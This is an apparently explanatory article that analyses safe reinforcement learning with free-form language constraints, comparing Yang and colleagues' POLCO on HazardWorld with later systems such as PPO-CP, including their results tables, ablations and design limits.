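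In the first stage, the interpreter learns from the random walks. In the second, its weights stay fixed while the policy learns to collect reward. Yang and colleagues use an algorithm called projection-based constrained policy optimization, or PCPO, which manages the budget without a Lagrange multiplier. Each update has two steps:

1. Find a policy close to the current one that earns more reward, ignoring the cost.
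2. Move to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the budget.

"Close" and "nearest" refer to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In the lava example, the first step might make the agent more likely to go straight across, and the second would then lower that probability just enough to meet the limit. The grid policy went through 2,500 such updates.

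In the 2021 version, the cost in the second step comes from the interpreter's mask rather than the simulator, so the policy learns to comply with the mask. If the mask regularly misses lava in some position, crossing there adds no cost, and training for reward can steer the agent toward such crossings whenever they are shorter. The agent's own count would show no violations, and only the ground-truth cost would reveal them.

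In principle, POLCO could learn everything at once, because the whole system is differentiable and a training signal from the agent's final choice of move could adjust every weight, back to those that process the first word of the sentence. In the 2020 version, Yang and colleagues avoid this because reinforcement learning would need far more data and computation, whereas the interpreter learns quickly from labeled examples. In the 2021 version, they add a safety reason, which is that the masks and thresholds are wrong early in joint training and the policy would be optimizing against them. They report observing this problem but give no figures for it.

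The safety reason is sound for the policy, but training the interpreter carries its own risk because a random walker doesn't avoid lava. That is harmless in a gridworld, but a real robot would spend many hours of the first stage breaking the rules to learn what they mean, unless the labels came from a simulator.

### Where the distance goes in a relational rule

It is less clear how POLCO represents a rule such as "keep at least two steps away from water." Yang and colleagues define the constraint mask as 1 wherever the view contains the hazard named in the sentence, and they set the budget of every relational rule to zero. If the mask marks only the water cells, the policy never receives the required distance, and the agent would have to behave the same way whether that distance was one step or three.

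The mask could also include a margin around the water. Counting steps without diagonals, the two possibilities look like this:

```
view               water only         water and margin
.  .  .  .  .      0  0  0  0  0      0  0  1  0  0
.  .  W  .  .      0  0  1  0  0      0  1  1  1  0
.  .  .  .  .      0  0  0  0  0      0  0  1  0  0
.  .  .  .  A      0  0  0  0  0      0  0  0  0  0
```

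The version with the margin seems more likely. It agrees with Yang and colleagues' statements elsewhere that the mask represents forbidden states. It would also explain why a simple baseline that predicts only the name of the hazard nearly matches the interpreter on the other rule types but does much worse on relational ones. If this is right, a relational mask is much harder to produce than a budgetary one, because the five numbers from the LSTM must encode the distance as well as the hazard, and the network must draw a margin of the correct width around every water cell.

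Everyday language also makes the width of the forbidden area uncertain. One of the paper's examples asks for at least three squares between the agent and the water, which literally means the agent must stay at least four steps away. Someone else might write "at least three steps away" and mean the same rule. If HazardWorld kept the forward-facing window of *BabyAI*, the mask also can't mark water directly behind the agent, because that water is outside the observed grid.

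### The robot version has no map

Yang and colleagues also built HazardWorld-robot, which uses Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues' simulated robot environments. The robot moves around a continuous space, with one control for driving and one for turning, and earns 4 points for reaching a goal. The rules concern five kinds of object: puddles called hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, buttons, and moving cubes called gremlins. There are 2,381 sentences, more than twice as many as for the grid.

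The robot's observation is a list of 109 numbers, including its position, its velocity and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to objects. There is no grid to mark, so the interpreter has a smaller job. It only predicts which kind of object the sentence is about and what the threshold is. A fixed table then turns the kind of object into a one-hot code, a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With five kinds, the table could look like this:

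| Object | Code |
|---|---|
| Hazard | 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Vase | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Pillar | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Button | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Gremlin | 0 0 0 0 1 |

POLCO attaches this code, the threshold and the state of the budget to the 109 numbers, and the policy network chooses the controls.

The code doesn't specify where the vases are. That information comes from the lidar. As Ray and colleagues explain, each lidar sensor in Safety Gym responds to only one kind of object. By default, the program computes the readings from its own list of objects instead of simulating beams, so the robot receives a clean, separate signal for vases and another for pillars. No part of the system has to recognize a vase, but the policy network still has to learn to treat the vase readings as dangerous when it receives the vase code.

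The crowdworkers received a picture of the environment along with a description, and some of their sentences identify objects by appearance, such as "dark blue circles" for the puddles. The robot has no camera and doesn't sense color, but the interpreter can learn from sentences and labels alone that "dark blue circle" corresponds to the first row of the table. Any mistake in the predicted object is therefore an error in interpreting the sentence.

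This design can handle new wordings and layouts because the table and the sensors stay the same. A new kind of object would need another row in the table, another set of lidar readings and a policy trained to use both. Yang and colleagues sketched, but did not build, an extension for robots with cameras. An image segmentation program would draw a box around each object, and the interpreter would fill the boxes around forbidden objects with 1s.

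## 2021: What the HazardWorld tests measured and found

Yang and colleagues trained POLCO on 787 of the 984 grid sentences and held out the other 197 for testing. They paired the training sentences with 10,000 random maps and the held-out sentences with 5,000. The robot had 1,905 sentences and 10,000 maps for training, and 476 sentences and 1,000 maps for testing. In the grid, the training and test conditions compare as follows:

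| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 787 | 197 others |
| Maps | Random | New ones from the same generator |
| Points for ball, box and key | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, −3 in the main test |
| Hazards | Lava, water, grass | The same |
| Rule types | Visit limit, minimum distance, order of events | The same |
| Rules behind the sentences | One fixed set | The same set |

The grid test of new wordings used 5,000 maps but only 197 held-out sentences, each appearing on about 25 maps, so it gives less evidence about wording than the number of maps suggests. The sentences were split 80–20 within each rule type, which leaves about 86 held-out sentences for visit limits, 52 for distances and 58 for the order of events. Misreading one distance sentence would affect about 2% of the distance test.

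### Eighteen meanings for 432 sentences

Visit limits combine one of three hazards with a number from 0 to 5, which allows 3 × 6 = 18 meanings. With 432 sentences, each meaning has 24 wordings on average, about 19 in the training set and 5 in the test set. The rules about order combine one of three triggers with one of three hazards, so they have at most nine meanings.

The test therefore measures whether an interpreter recognizes new wordings of a fixed set of rules. An interpreter that has learned 19 ways to say "no more than four steps on water" has to recognize a twentieth. This is useful because people phrase the same rule differently, but the test doesn't show whether POLCO can handle a limit of seven or a fourth hazard. Nor does it show whether POLCO could combine "grass" with "four" after meeting them only in separate sentences. Withholding every sentence that limits grass to four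 steps would have tested that, much as Bahdanau and colleagues withheld combinations of colors and shapes. POLCO might well have passed, because it handles the hazard and the number with separate networks.

The vocabulary was also less varied than "free-form text" suggests. Yang and colleagues print 15 valid examples from the grid, and all of them use the prompt's word for the hazard rather than a synonym such as "magma". The keyword script that helped clean the data in the 2021 version may have narrowed the vocabulary further. If its keywords included the hazard names, it would have rejected a sentence about "molten rock".

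### How accurately the interpreter marked the cells

The 2020 version includes a direct test of the interpreter, which the 2021 version leaves out. Yang and colleagues generated 5,000 pairs of held-out sentences and maps and compared the predicted masks with the true ones, cell by cell. Their baseline was a simple word-count model. It records how often each word occurs in training sentences about each hazard, then chooses the hazard with the highest score for the new sentence:

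score(hazard) = P(hazard) × Π P(word | hazard)

The product runs over all the words in the sentence and ignores their order.

| Rule type | Correct cells, interpreter | Correct cells, word counts | AUC, interpreter | Budget error, interpreter | Budget error, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit limit | 96.06% | 95.86% | 98.17% | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Minimum distance | 81.46% | 65.49% | 90.71% | 0.04 | 0.52 |
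| Order of events | 91.84% | 91.36% | 96.99% | 0.0002 | 0.22 |

The budget error is the mean squared error. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the interpreter scores a random forbidden cell higher than a random permitted one.

For visit limits, the LSTM marked only 0.2 percentage points more cells correctly than the word counts. Spotting the hazard's name is usually enough to identify the hazard in these sentences. The LSTM helped more in predicting the limit itself, with a typical error of about 0.46 steps, compared with 0.86 for the word counts. The low budget errors for the other two rule types mean little, because the correct budget there is always zero.

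The share of correct cells also understates misreadings, because most cells contain no hazard. Suppose a view of 49 cells has five lava cells and five water cells. An interpreter that confuses lava with water gets ten cells wrong and scores about 80%. If it made this mistake on one sentence in five and no other mistakes, its average would be 96%, about what both systems scored. The hazard density in this example is invented but plausible, because an agent moving at random under a total ban stepped on the banned hazard 17.8 times in an episode of at most 200 moves.

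A model using only word counts cannot distinguish the trigger from the hazard in "don't walk on water after walking on grass," yet it scored 91.36% on constraints about the order of events. Empty cells probably explain this result too, because the correct mask is all zeros until the agent touches the trigger. Better evidence that the interpreter learned something about order comes from a single example, not a measurement. In that example, the interpreter's mask stays near zero until the agent steps on grass and then marks the hazard accurately.

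Distance rules were the hardest. The interpreter got about nine of the 49 cells wrong, and the word-count model got about 17 wrong. The interpreter may have misread the distance, or read it correctly and drawn the margin badly. Yang and colleagues give only the held-out scores, so it is unknown how much the new wordings reduced accuracy for any of the three rule types. Scores on training sentences with the same maps would have shown this and helped to separate the two kinds of error.

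### Unseen sentences with the original reward

The next test measured the behavior of the whole agent. The reward was the same as in training, but the sentences and maps were new. Yang and colleagues compared POLCO with five alternatives:

- **Masks, cost ignored.** This agent has POLCO's policy network and receives its masks, but it trains only for reward, using an algorithm called trust region policy optimization (TRPO).
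- **Masks, fixed penalty.** The same network loses one point for each violation.
- **Fusion, cost limited.** One network processes the observation, an LSTM processes the sentence, and further layers turn the two vectors into an action. There is no mask and no explicit budget. Training uses PCPO, the same constrained algorithm as POLCO.
- **Fusion, cost ignored.** This is the fusion network trained only for reward.
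- **Random walk.** The agent chooses each move at random.

In each cell below, the first number is the average reward, out of a possible 6. The second is the average cost minus the budget, so a negative value means the agent stayed under budget on average.

| Agent | Limit 0 | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Distance | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLCO | 5.0 / 1.9 | 5.0 / 0.3 | 5.1 / −1.1 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 5.1 / 1.0 |
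| Masks, cost ignored | 5.7 / 8.0 | 5.7 / 7.1 | 5.7 / 2.4 | 5.1 / 17.3 | 5.8 / 2.5 |
| Masks, fixed penalty | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.2 / −0.8 | 0.3 / −3.8 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 4.5 |
| Fusion, cost limited | 0.5 / 4.0 | 0.5 / 2.3 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 11.3 |
| Fusion, cost ignored | 3.6 / 12.1 | 3.5 / 10.2 | 3.6 / 8.7 | 2.2 / 11.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Random walk | 1.2 / 17.8 | 1.2 / 15.8 | 1.2 / 13.8 | 0.9 / 19.1 | 1.1 / 9.8 |

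POLCO has the best combination of reward and safety in most of this table, but it does not reliably obey the rules. When the rule banned a hazard outright, POLCO still stepped on it an average of 1.9 times per episode. The agent with a fixed penalty broke the ban much less often but earned almost no reward.

POLCO also responded only weakly to the limit stated in the sentence. Adding the limit back to the second figure gives the total number of hazard steps, which was 1.9 under a limit of zero, 2.3 under a limit of two and 2.9 under a limit of four. Raising the limit by four therefore added only one hazard step. Additional crossings may have earned little, since the reward hardly changed, but that doesn't explain why the agent kept crossing hazards when the limit was zero. The constrained fusion agent took between 4.0 and 4.3 hazard steps whatever the limit, so the number seems to have had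 no effect on it.

Under distance rules, POLCO committed no violations but earned 1.1 points, barely more than the random walk. It may have overestimated the forbidden area, or its mask may have been accurate and wide margins left little room to move. But wide margins would be expected to make the random walk break distance rules much more often than a ban on a single hazard, and it broke them only slightly more often, 19.1 times per episode compared with 17.8. The maps for distance rules may have contained fewer hazards.

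Small differences in the table are weak evidence. The agent that received the masks but ignored the cost had no incentive to respond to the limit, yet its total hazard steps were 8.0, 9.1 and 6.4 under the three limits. Yang and colleagues mark error bars as "not applicable" in their reproducibility checklist. The two fusion results for the order of events may be in the wrong rows, because they show an agent trained only for reward earning none, which would be strange.

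### Ablations with a perfect interpreter

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Yang and colleagues report that the full policy network earned 5.12% more reward, and that removing the constraint mask raised violations by 66.67%. They ran these tests only on visit limits, and used the true mask and budget instead of the interpreter's predictions.

This choice isolates the policy network, so both percentages would be the same even if the interpreter had confused lava with water in every sentence. They show that the policy makes good use of a correct mask, but they don't measure how often the interpreter produces one, which a user would also need to know.

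The numbers behind the percentages are in the 2020 version:

| Policy network, with true masks and budgets | Limit 0 | Limit 2 | Limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5.4 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 0.2 | 5.5 / −0.9 |
| Without the constraint mask | 3.9 / 2.5 | 4.1 / 0.8 | 4.0 / −1.8 |
| Without the budget mask | 5.2 / 2.3 | 5.2 / 0.2 | 5.2 / −1.6 |
| Without the separate budget input | 4.5 / 1.6 | 4.6 / 0.2 | 4.6 / −1.2 |

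The 66.67% is the increase from 1.5 to 2.5 violations under a total ban. The extra violation may occur because the budget mask then starts at zero everywhere, so an agent without the constraint mask has to step on the forbidden hazard once to identify it. The 5.12% matches the average gain over the version without the budget mask, the smallest of the three gains.

Across the ablation and the earlier test, POLCO under a total ban had 1.9 violations and a reward of 5.0 with predicted masks and budgets, and 1.5 violations and a reward of 5.4 with true ones. If the runs are comparable, about four fifths of the violations come from the policy and would remain even with a perfect interpreter. The difference of 0.4 violations is small enough to be noise, and it gives no sign that misread sentences were the main problem with visit limits. They may have been a bigger problem with distance rules, where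 the masks were much worse, but Yang and colleagues ran no ablation on those rules.

### A new reward, several rules and a robot

The main test in the 2021 version changed the task. The key, previously the most valuable object, now subtracted 3 points, so an agent that still headed for it lost reward. Yang and colleagues froze the interpreter and fine-tuned the policy on the new reward, using the held-out sentences. The simulator supplied no constraint penalties, so the policy had to rely on those the interpreter predicted.

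Fine-tuning on test sentences causes little leakage here, because the interpreter that reads them is frozen and the policy never receives the words. The policy can still learn to exploit the interpreter's mistakes on those sentences.

POLCO earned more reward than the baselines and exceeded its budgets by less for all three rule types. This supports separating the interpreter from the policy, since POLCO carried over its knowledge of the rules while the policy learned a different task. But the comparison favors POLCO, because the fusion agent has no interpreter to predict costs and so presumably had only the new reward to learn from during fine-tuning. Its violations may be due as much to the missing cost signal as to any failure to transfer what it had learned about the sentences.

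In the abstract, Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward and 1.8 times fewer violations. In the introduction, they put "up to" before the second ratio as well. The reward ratio depends heavily on how little the weakest baseline earns. In the 2020 results, POLCO earned ten times as much under a total ban as the constrained fusion agent, which earned only 0.5 points out of 6.

Another test imposed several rules at once. The policy had trained with one rule per episode and received no fine-tuning, and the reward stayed the same. The program simply added the constraint masks together. If one sentence bans lava and another bans water, the sum has a 1 on both:

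```
view         lava mask    water mask   sum
L  .  W      1  0  0      0  0  1      1  0  1
.  A  .      0  0  0      0  0  0      0  0  0
```

Yang and colleagues found that POLCO again had higher reward and lower cost than the baselines. This is generalization, because the policy had never been given two prohibitions together. But the programmers supplied the method for combining prohibitions, which is to add their masks. Adding masks works for rules that all apply at once. It cannot represent a sentence that makes an exception to another, because it can never turn a forbidden cell into a permitted one.

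The robot had to reach four additional goals on each map, which raised the maximum reward to 20. POLCO did better than the baselines in most cases, a weaker result than in the grid. For visit limits with a budget of zero, the fusion agent that ignored cost earned the most reward but committed a great many violations. The random-walk agent committed few because random forces on the robot's motors hardly moved it. The robot's interpreter outputs only one of five kinds of object and a number, so the robot task mainly tests whether the policy can use that information with continuous controls and moving obstacles.

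### LavaWall, a map from outside the generator

All of the tests described so far used maps from the same generator as the training maps. The one exception is in the 2020 version of the paper, where Yang and colleagues trained agents in HazardWorld and tested them in LavaWall, an existing gridworld task in which lava is the only hazard. The reward and the rules of movement stayed the same, and the constraints were HazardWorld sentences that limit visits to lava. Yang and colleagues dropped this test from the 2021 version.

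| Agent | Limit 0 | Limit 2 | Limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLCO | 3.7 / 2.9 | 3.9 / 2.1 | 4.5 / 1.8 |
| Masks, cost ignored | 4.5 / 54.7 | 4.5 / 52.7 | 4.5 / 50.7 |
| Masks, fixed penalty | 1.8 / 0.0 | 1.8 / −2.0 | 1.8 / −4.0 |
| Fusion, cost limited | 0.7 / 7.4 | 0.7 / 5.4 | 0.7 / 3.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that POLCO generalizes better to unseen environments than the baselines, and most of the comparisons support this. In LavaWall, however, POLCO exceeded every limit on violations, while the fixed-penalty agent never touched the lava. With a limit of four, POLCO went from 1.1 steps below the limit in HazardWorld to 1.8 steps above it in LavaWall. Yang and colleagues also score agents by subtracting excess violations from reward. On this measure, the fixed-penalty agent beat POLCO by 1.8 to 0.8 under a total ban and tied with it under a limit of two.

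The sentences came from the same collection as before and concerned only one hazard, so they should have been no harder to understand. The additional violations must come mostly from the new map. Either the interpreter marked unfamiliar arrangements of lava less accurately, or the policy had not learned to move around them. A score for the masks in LavaWall would have shown which, but Yang and colleagues give none. The test is the best evidence in either version that a new layout can cause violations even when the wording is familiar.

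### Why a new rule type was out of reach

POLCO has no interpreter for a fourth rule type, and its policy can receive only grids and a number. These limits affect different rules in different ways. The first rule below comes from Yang and colleagues, and the others are invented:

| Rule | Could a mask and a budget express it? | What POLCO lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water." | Yes, by marking lava until the agent touches water | Suitable training scenarios: the workers' prompt describes triggers that create danger |
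| "Never step on lava twice in a row." | Yes, by marking lava only while the agent stands on lava | An interpreter trained to do this |
| "Make no more than fifty moves." | Yes, by marking every cell and setting the budget to fifty | Any training with such masks, or with budgets above five |
| "Touch some grass before you finish." | No, because the agent breaks the rule by never going somewhere | An output that could represent an obligation |

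A pretrained encoder could help POLCO understand all four sentences, but it would not supply any of the missing parts.

A single interpreter for all three rule types would have removed the need to choose between interpreters, but it would still have had a weak basis for learning what rules in general can be like. The grid's training set has 787 wordings but only three rule types. Yang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They present the separate interpreters as an advantage, because each can suit its rule type, and they expect future versions of the benchmark to add new types. Their evaluation deliberately keeps the set of underlying rules fixed.

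### How later papers describe POLCO

Several later papers contrast their own systems with POLCO, and some describe it incorrectly. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* that earlier systems worked with "structured language", citing both Prakash and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. The description fits only the work of Prakash and colleagues, since crowdworkers wrote the sentences for Yang and colleagues' HazardWorld in their own words.

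POLCO's held-out tests consisted of new sentences, but every one expressed a familiar kind of rule, mostly in familiar words. Lou and colleagues also argue that POLCO cannot handle free-form or new constraints because its training is supervised. That objection is less fair, because supervised training does not prevent a model from handling new sentences.

Descriptions of POLCO's supervision are also unreliable. Lou and colleagues wrote that the method did not need the ground-truth cost. This is correct for policy training in the 2021 version, which uses predicted costs, but not for the interpreter, which learns from true masks and budgets. Wang, Fang and colleagues went further in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2026), writing that the interpreter identifies the relevant objects "without explicit supervision". They also repeated the claim about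 structured language.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, describe the supervision more accurately. They object that POLCO's method requires labels for the hazards in every observation, and that no earlier system handles all kinds of rule in a single framework. Both criticisms are fair. But HazardWorld already covered visit limits and the order of events, although they say that earlier work mainly used rules about a single state or object, such as "Don't touch lava," and present a limit of three touches as an example of their own, more general kind of rule.

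These errors affect how much progress later systems appear to make. POLCO had already handled crowdworkers' sentences, so a later system's success with them would not be new. To show progress, it has to cope better than POLCO with unfamiliar vocabulary, rule types or maps. The experiments by Lou and colleagues cannot show this directly, because they do not compare against POLCO and they use the HazardWorld grid with 20 sentences, each telling the agent to avoid one kind of hazard.

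## January 2024: Pretrained language models judge the cost

POLCO's LSTMs learned their vocabulary from 787 sentences. In January 2024, Lou and colleagues posted a system that starts from language models pretrained on very large text collections. They call it PPO-CP, where PPO is the learning algorithm and CP stands for cost prediction. PPO-CP describes the agent's situation in a sentence and compares that sentence with the rule. If the two are similar enough, it counts the rule as broken and assigns a cost of 1.

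### From a rule to a penalty

Lou and colleagues calculate the cost in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5, a language model that generates text, condenses the rule into a short, plain sentence.
2. A small pretrained encoder from Reimers and Gurevych's Sentence-BERT family turns that sentence into a vector, h_c.
3. A scene descriptor, which is a hand-written program, fills in a sentence template from the agent's observation and action. The same encoder turns the result into a second vector, h_o.
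4. The program computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors and compares it with a fixed threshold T:

ĉ = 1 if cos(h_c, h_o) > T, and 0 otherwise

The first two steps happen once per episode, and the other two happen at every move. The threshold T is 0.4 in the HazardWorld grid and 0.55 in a robot environment. The robot environment may need a higher threshold because all four of its hazards have "hazard" in their names, which would make any rule somewhat similar to any description.

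Ziyan Wang and Yali Du, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on a version for teams of agents, and the 2024 preprint on that version gives its rules and templates in full. One of the grid rules from Wang and colleagues gives the agent magic shoes for lava and meadow, then adds, "But you cannot swim." The rule also warns about collisions, but this example ignores that warning. A good condensed rule would be "Do not enter water." The table below compares the original and condensed rules with descriptions from the preprint's templates, using similarity values invented for illustration.

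| Scene description | Similarity to original rule | Similarity to condensed rule | Correct cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is on a water tile. Hazard detected! | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Agent is adjacent to a water tile. Hazard nearby! | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Agent is on a lava tile. Hazard detected! | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Agent is on a safe tile. No hazards detected. | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the original rule wrongly assigns a cost to crossing lava, which the shoes allow, and no cost to entering water. The rule contains the word "lava" but not "water", and cosine similarity can't distinguish a permitted hazard from a forbidden one. The condensed rule fixes both errors but adds a false alarm, because a description of standing next to water closely resembles a rule about water.

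### Fine-tuning on pairs of rules

Lou and colleagues fine-tune the encoder on pairs of condensed rules. The loss for a batch of n pairs is

L = (1/n) Σ ½ ( Y − cos(h₁, h₂) )²

where h₁ and h₂ are the vectors of the two rules. The target Y is 1 if both rules forbid the same thing and 0 if they don't. Suppose that two lava rules have a similarity of 0.7. They contribute ½ × 0.3² = 0.045 to the loss. A lava rule and a water rule with a similarity of 0.6 contribute ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, so training mostly works on pushing those two apart. The fine-tuning lasts ten rounds of 128 random pairs, or 1,280 pairs in all.

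Lou and colleagues call this a contrastive loss. It needs labels, because someone has to know what each rule forbids to set Y. The crowdworkers' prompts supplied the same information for HazardWorld. The contrastive loss requires much less labeling, however, because nobody has to mark cells in up to a million views.

The loss also never compares a rule with a scene description, although the cost depends entirely on that comparison. Any benefit has to be indirect. "Avoid lava" and "avoid water" differ in one word, so an encoder that learns to separate them has to give that word more weight. The added weight would also help it separate descriptions of lava from descriptions of water.

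The benefit was large on the grid layout where Lou and colleagues measured it:

| Encoder | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 89.8% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| Not fine-tuned | 87.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% |

Recall is the share of true violations that the system catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 is their harmonic mean. For every 1,000 true violations, fine-tuning the encoder reduced missed violations from 134 to 20 and false alarms from about 125 to about 111.

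Part of this gap may come from the threshold. Lowering T catches more violations but also causes more false alarms, and a value that suits the fine-tuned encoder may be too high for the other encoder. A comparison across all thresholds, like the AUC that Yang and colleagues gave for POLCO's masks, would have settled this. The F1 scores also can't be compared with POLCO's share of correct cells, because F1 doesn't count correctly identified harmless steps.

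### Five tasks and twenty rules

Lou and colleagues tested PPO-CP on two grid layouts and three versions of a robot task. In the "random" layout, lava, water and grass are scattered. The "longpath" layout is all lava except for a single winding path. The agent has 300 moves to collect the ball, box and key, whose value falls steadily to a tenth of the original.

The robot drives to a goal while avoiding one of four types of hazard: poisonous, burning, radioactive or biological. The easy, medium and hard versions contain 8, 16 and 24 hazard objects. Each environment has 20 rules, and every method ran with four random seeds.

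PPO-CP learned about as safely as agents that receive the same rule vectors but train on the true cost from the simulator, and much more safely than plain PPO, which ignores cost. On some tasks it committed fewer violations than the agents with the true cost. Lou and colleagues suspect that PPO-CP mistakes some risky but permitted actions, like walking along the edge of a cliff, for violations, and so learns to be more careful. About one in ten of its alarms were false, which fits this explanation. Standing beside lava would be an obvious source of false alarms if the descriptor mentions neighboring hazards, as the templates in the later preprint do. If the explanation is right, the extra safety is a side effect of an inaccurate cost and would disappear in a task where the agent has to pass close to a hazard.

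On the random layout, both PPO-CP and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and the true cost also earned more reward than plain PPO. Lou and colleagues explain that agents with a cost hurry to finish because a shorter episode leaves less time for violations, and hurrying preserves the value of the objects. But plain PPO gains just as much reward from hurrying and has no rules to obey, so no constrained agent could have earned more if plain PPO had found the best policy. Its lower reward therefore reflects incomplete training, which makes it a poor baseline for measuring how much reward agents lose by obeying the rules.

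PPO-CP covers fewer kinds of rule than HazardWorld's original tests. The programmer sets its cost budget, whereas POLCO predicts the budget from the sentence, so under PPO-CP "Don't step on lava more than twice" would have the same budget as "Never step on lava." PPO-CP also uses a single multiplier for all 20 rules, so an agent can meet the budget on average while breaking one rule often and the others rarely.

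The policy network receives the observation and the rule's vector, but no map of forbidden cells. During training it has to learn from the predicted costs which hazard each vector refers to. POLCO's policy could follow any mask, including one produced from a new sentence, whereas PPO-CP's policy can follow a new sentence only if the sentence's vector is close to one seen in training. Fine-tuning therefore also helps the policy follow new sentences, because it moves the vectors of rules about the same hazard closer together.

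### Condensing the rule, or asking GPT directly

To measure what GPT-3.5 contributes, Lou and colleagues removed it and encoded the original rules. On the longpath layout, violations rose from 3.2 to 6.8 per episode, while the reward stayed about the same. Cost prediction also became much less accurate.

Such errors can lead to many violations on Longpath, because lava covers almost all of the map. If the encoder misses a lava ban, nothing stops the agent from walking across the lava. Rules about water or grass cannot be broken there. If the averages include episodes with those rules, and a third of the rules ban lava, then 3.2 violations per episode overall means an average of nearly ten in episodes where lava was forbidden. Condensing halved the number of violations, but the agent still did not reliably obey the rule.

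The result also suggests that PPO-CP's ability to handle new wording depends mainly on GPT-3.5. In the 2026 version of their team system, Wang and colleagues describe prompting the language model to summarize each rule in one sentence, normalize synonyms and match the environment's templates. If GPT-3.5 did something similar here, it would turn 20 varied rules into a handful of nearly identical sentences, and the encoder would receive hardly any unusual wording. A mistake in condensing would also be hard to recover from, because neither the encoder nor the policy receives the original rule.

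Lou and colleagues also tried a simpler design on longpath. They gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 the rule and the scene description, asked whether the agent had violated the rule, and used the answer as the cost. With GPT-3.5, the agent had the lowest reward and the most violations of any version tested. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations, and the agent gradually learned to earn a high reward, but PPO-CP had a higher reward, fewer violations and a more accurate cost.

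This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since both models were several generations old by late 2026. Even at the time, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggested that the poor results came from the limits of the available models, so the comparison gives no reason to think that cosine similarity works better than a capable language model. Similarity did have a practical advantage, because the large model had to process only the rule, while a small encoder handled the thousands of moves.

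### Why the LSTM failed at one job and managed the other

The most informative experiment replaced the pretrained encoder with an LSTM with random initial weights. GPT-3.5 still condensed the rules, and Lou and colleagues trained the LSTM on pairs of rules for ten rounds, as they had with the pretrained encoder. The LSTM's cost predictions were very poor, and training collapsed for the agent that relied on them. But when the simulator supplied the true cost, an agent with the same kind of LSTM performed very well.

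The two results fit together because PPO-CP uses the rule's vector for two different jobs:

| Job | What the vectors need | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the policy which rule applies | Rules about different hazards get different vectors | Succeeded |
| Predict the cost | A rule and a matching scene description point in similar directions | Failed |

The first job is easy. Twenty arbitrary codes would be enough, because an agent that receives the true cost can learn by trial and error that one code means water incurs a cost and another means lava does. The second job can't be learned this way, because the cost has to be right before the agent can learn anything from it. The encoder must therefore already place "Do not enter water" close to a report that the agent is on a water tile.

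The LSTM therefore failed to match two sentences about the same thing, one prohibiting it and the other reporting it. The policy could tell the rules apart using the LSTM's vectors, and the descriptor had already put the lava on the map into words, so neither of those steps can be at fault. Pretraining can repair this kind of reading error.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about LSTMs in general. The two encoders started with very different amounts of training, though Lou and colleagues describe the ten rounds of training as a way to make the comparison fair. The pretrained encoder only had to adjust what it had already learned from a large amount of text, while the LSTM had to learn its entire vocabulary from 1,280 pairs of rules. If a word appeared in the scene descriptions but in none of those rules, the LSTM still had a random vector for it when the cost module began making comparisons.

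POLCO's LSTMs, trained on far more labeled data, usually identified the hazard under visit limits, so more training can help an LSTM. A fairer test would have trained the new LSTM on labeled pairs of rules and scene descriptions until it stopped improving. The experiment shows only that, with 1,280 labeled pairs of rules, the pretrained encoder produced a usable cost and the LSTM did not.

The success with the true cost shows only that the policy could learn during training what the LSTM's vectors stood for. No test used sentences that were absent from training. Hill and colleagues' agents without pretraining had also done well on familiar commands but failed on synonyms.

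### The descriptor does the grounding by hand

Lou and colleagues emphasize that PPO-CP never needs the ground-truth cost. This is true in the sense that the agent trains only on predicted costs. But the scene descriptor has access to much the same information, as a simplified example shows:

```
scene descriptor
    if the agent's cell is lava:
        description = "Agent is on a lava tile."

hand-coded cost for a lava ban
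    if the agent's cell is lava:
        cost = 1
```

Both programs check the same condition. Someone has already written code to detect lava in the simulator's data, so the language models only have to connect the rule with the word "lava". POLCO's mask network had to learn from examples how lava appears in the data.

Lou and colleagues' arguments against hand-coded costs include the point that whoever writes a cost function has to know about every harmful object in the environment, or an unexpected hazard may damage the agent. This applies equally to whoever writes the descriptor. If no template exists for acid, a rule against touching acid produces no useful comparison, however well the encoder represents the word.

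The descriptor saves work when there are many rules, because a programmer writes it once for each environment instead of coding a cost function for each new prohibition. The saving is small for 20 grid rules about three kinds of hazard, which three short cost functions would cover. It would be larger for hundreds of rules about dozens of objects.

Adding a new hazard could also be easier than with POLCO. If a programmer added ice to the grid and wrote a template to describe it, the pretrained encoder could probably match "Keep off the ice" with the new description without the labeled examples of ice that POLCO's mask network would need. The policy would still have to train on the new costs, and Lou and colleagues did not test adding a new hazard.

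The cost module works on new layouts because the descriptor's code describes a lava tile the same way wherever the tile lies. Only the policy can fail on an unfamiliar map. The module can't handle new rule types that depend on earlier events, because the descriptor works from one observation and one action at a time. Its sentences don't record how often the agent has touched lava or whether it crossed water first, so no encoder could recover that history from them.

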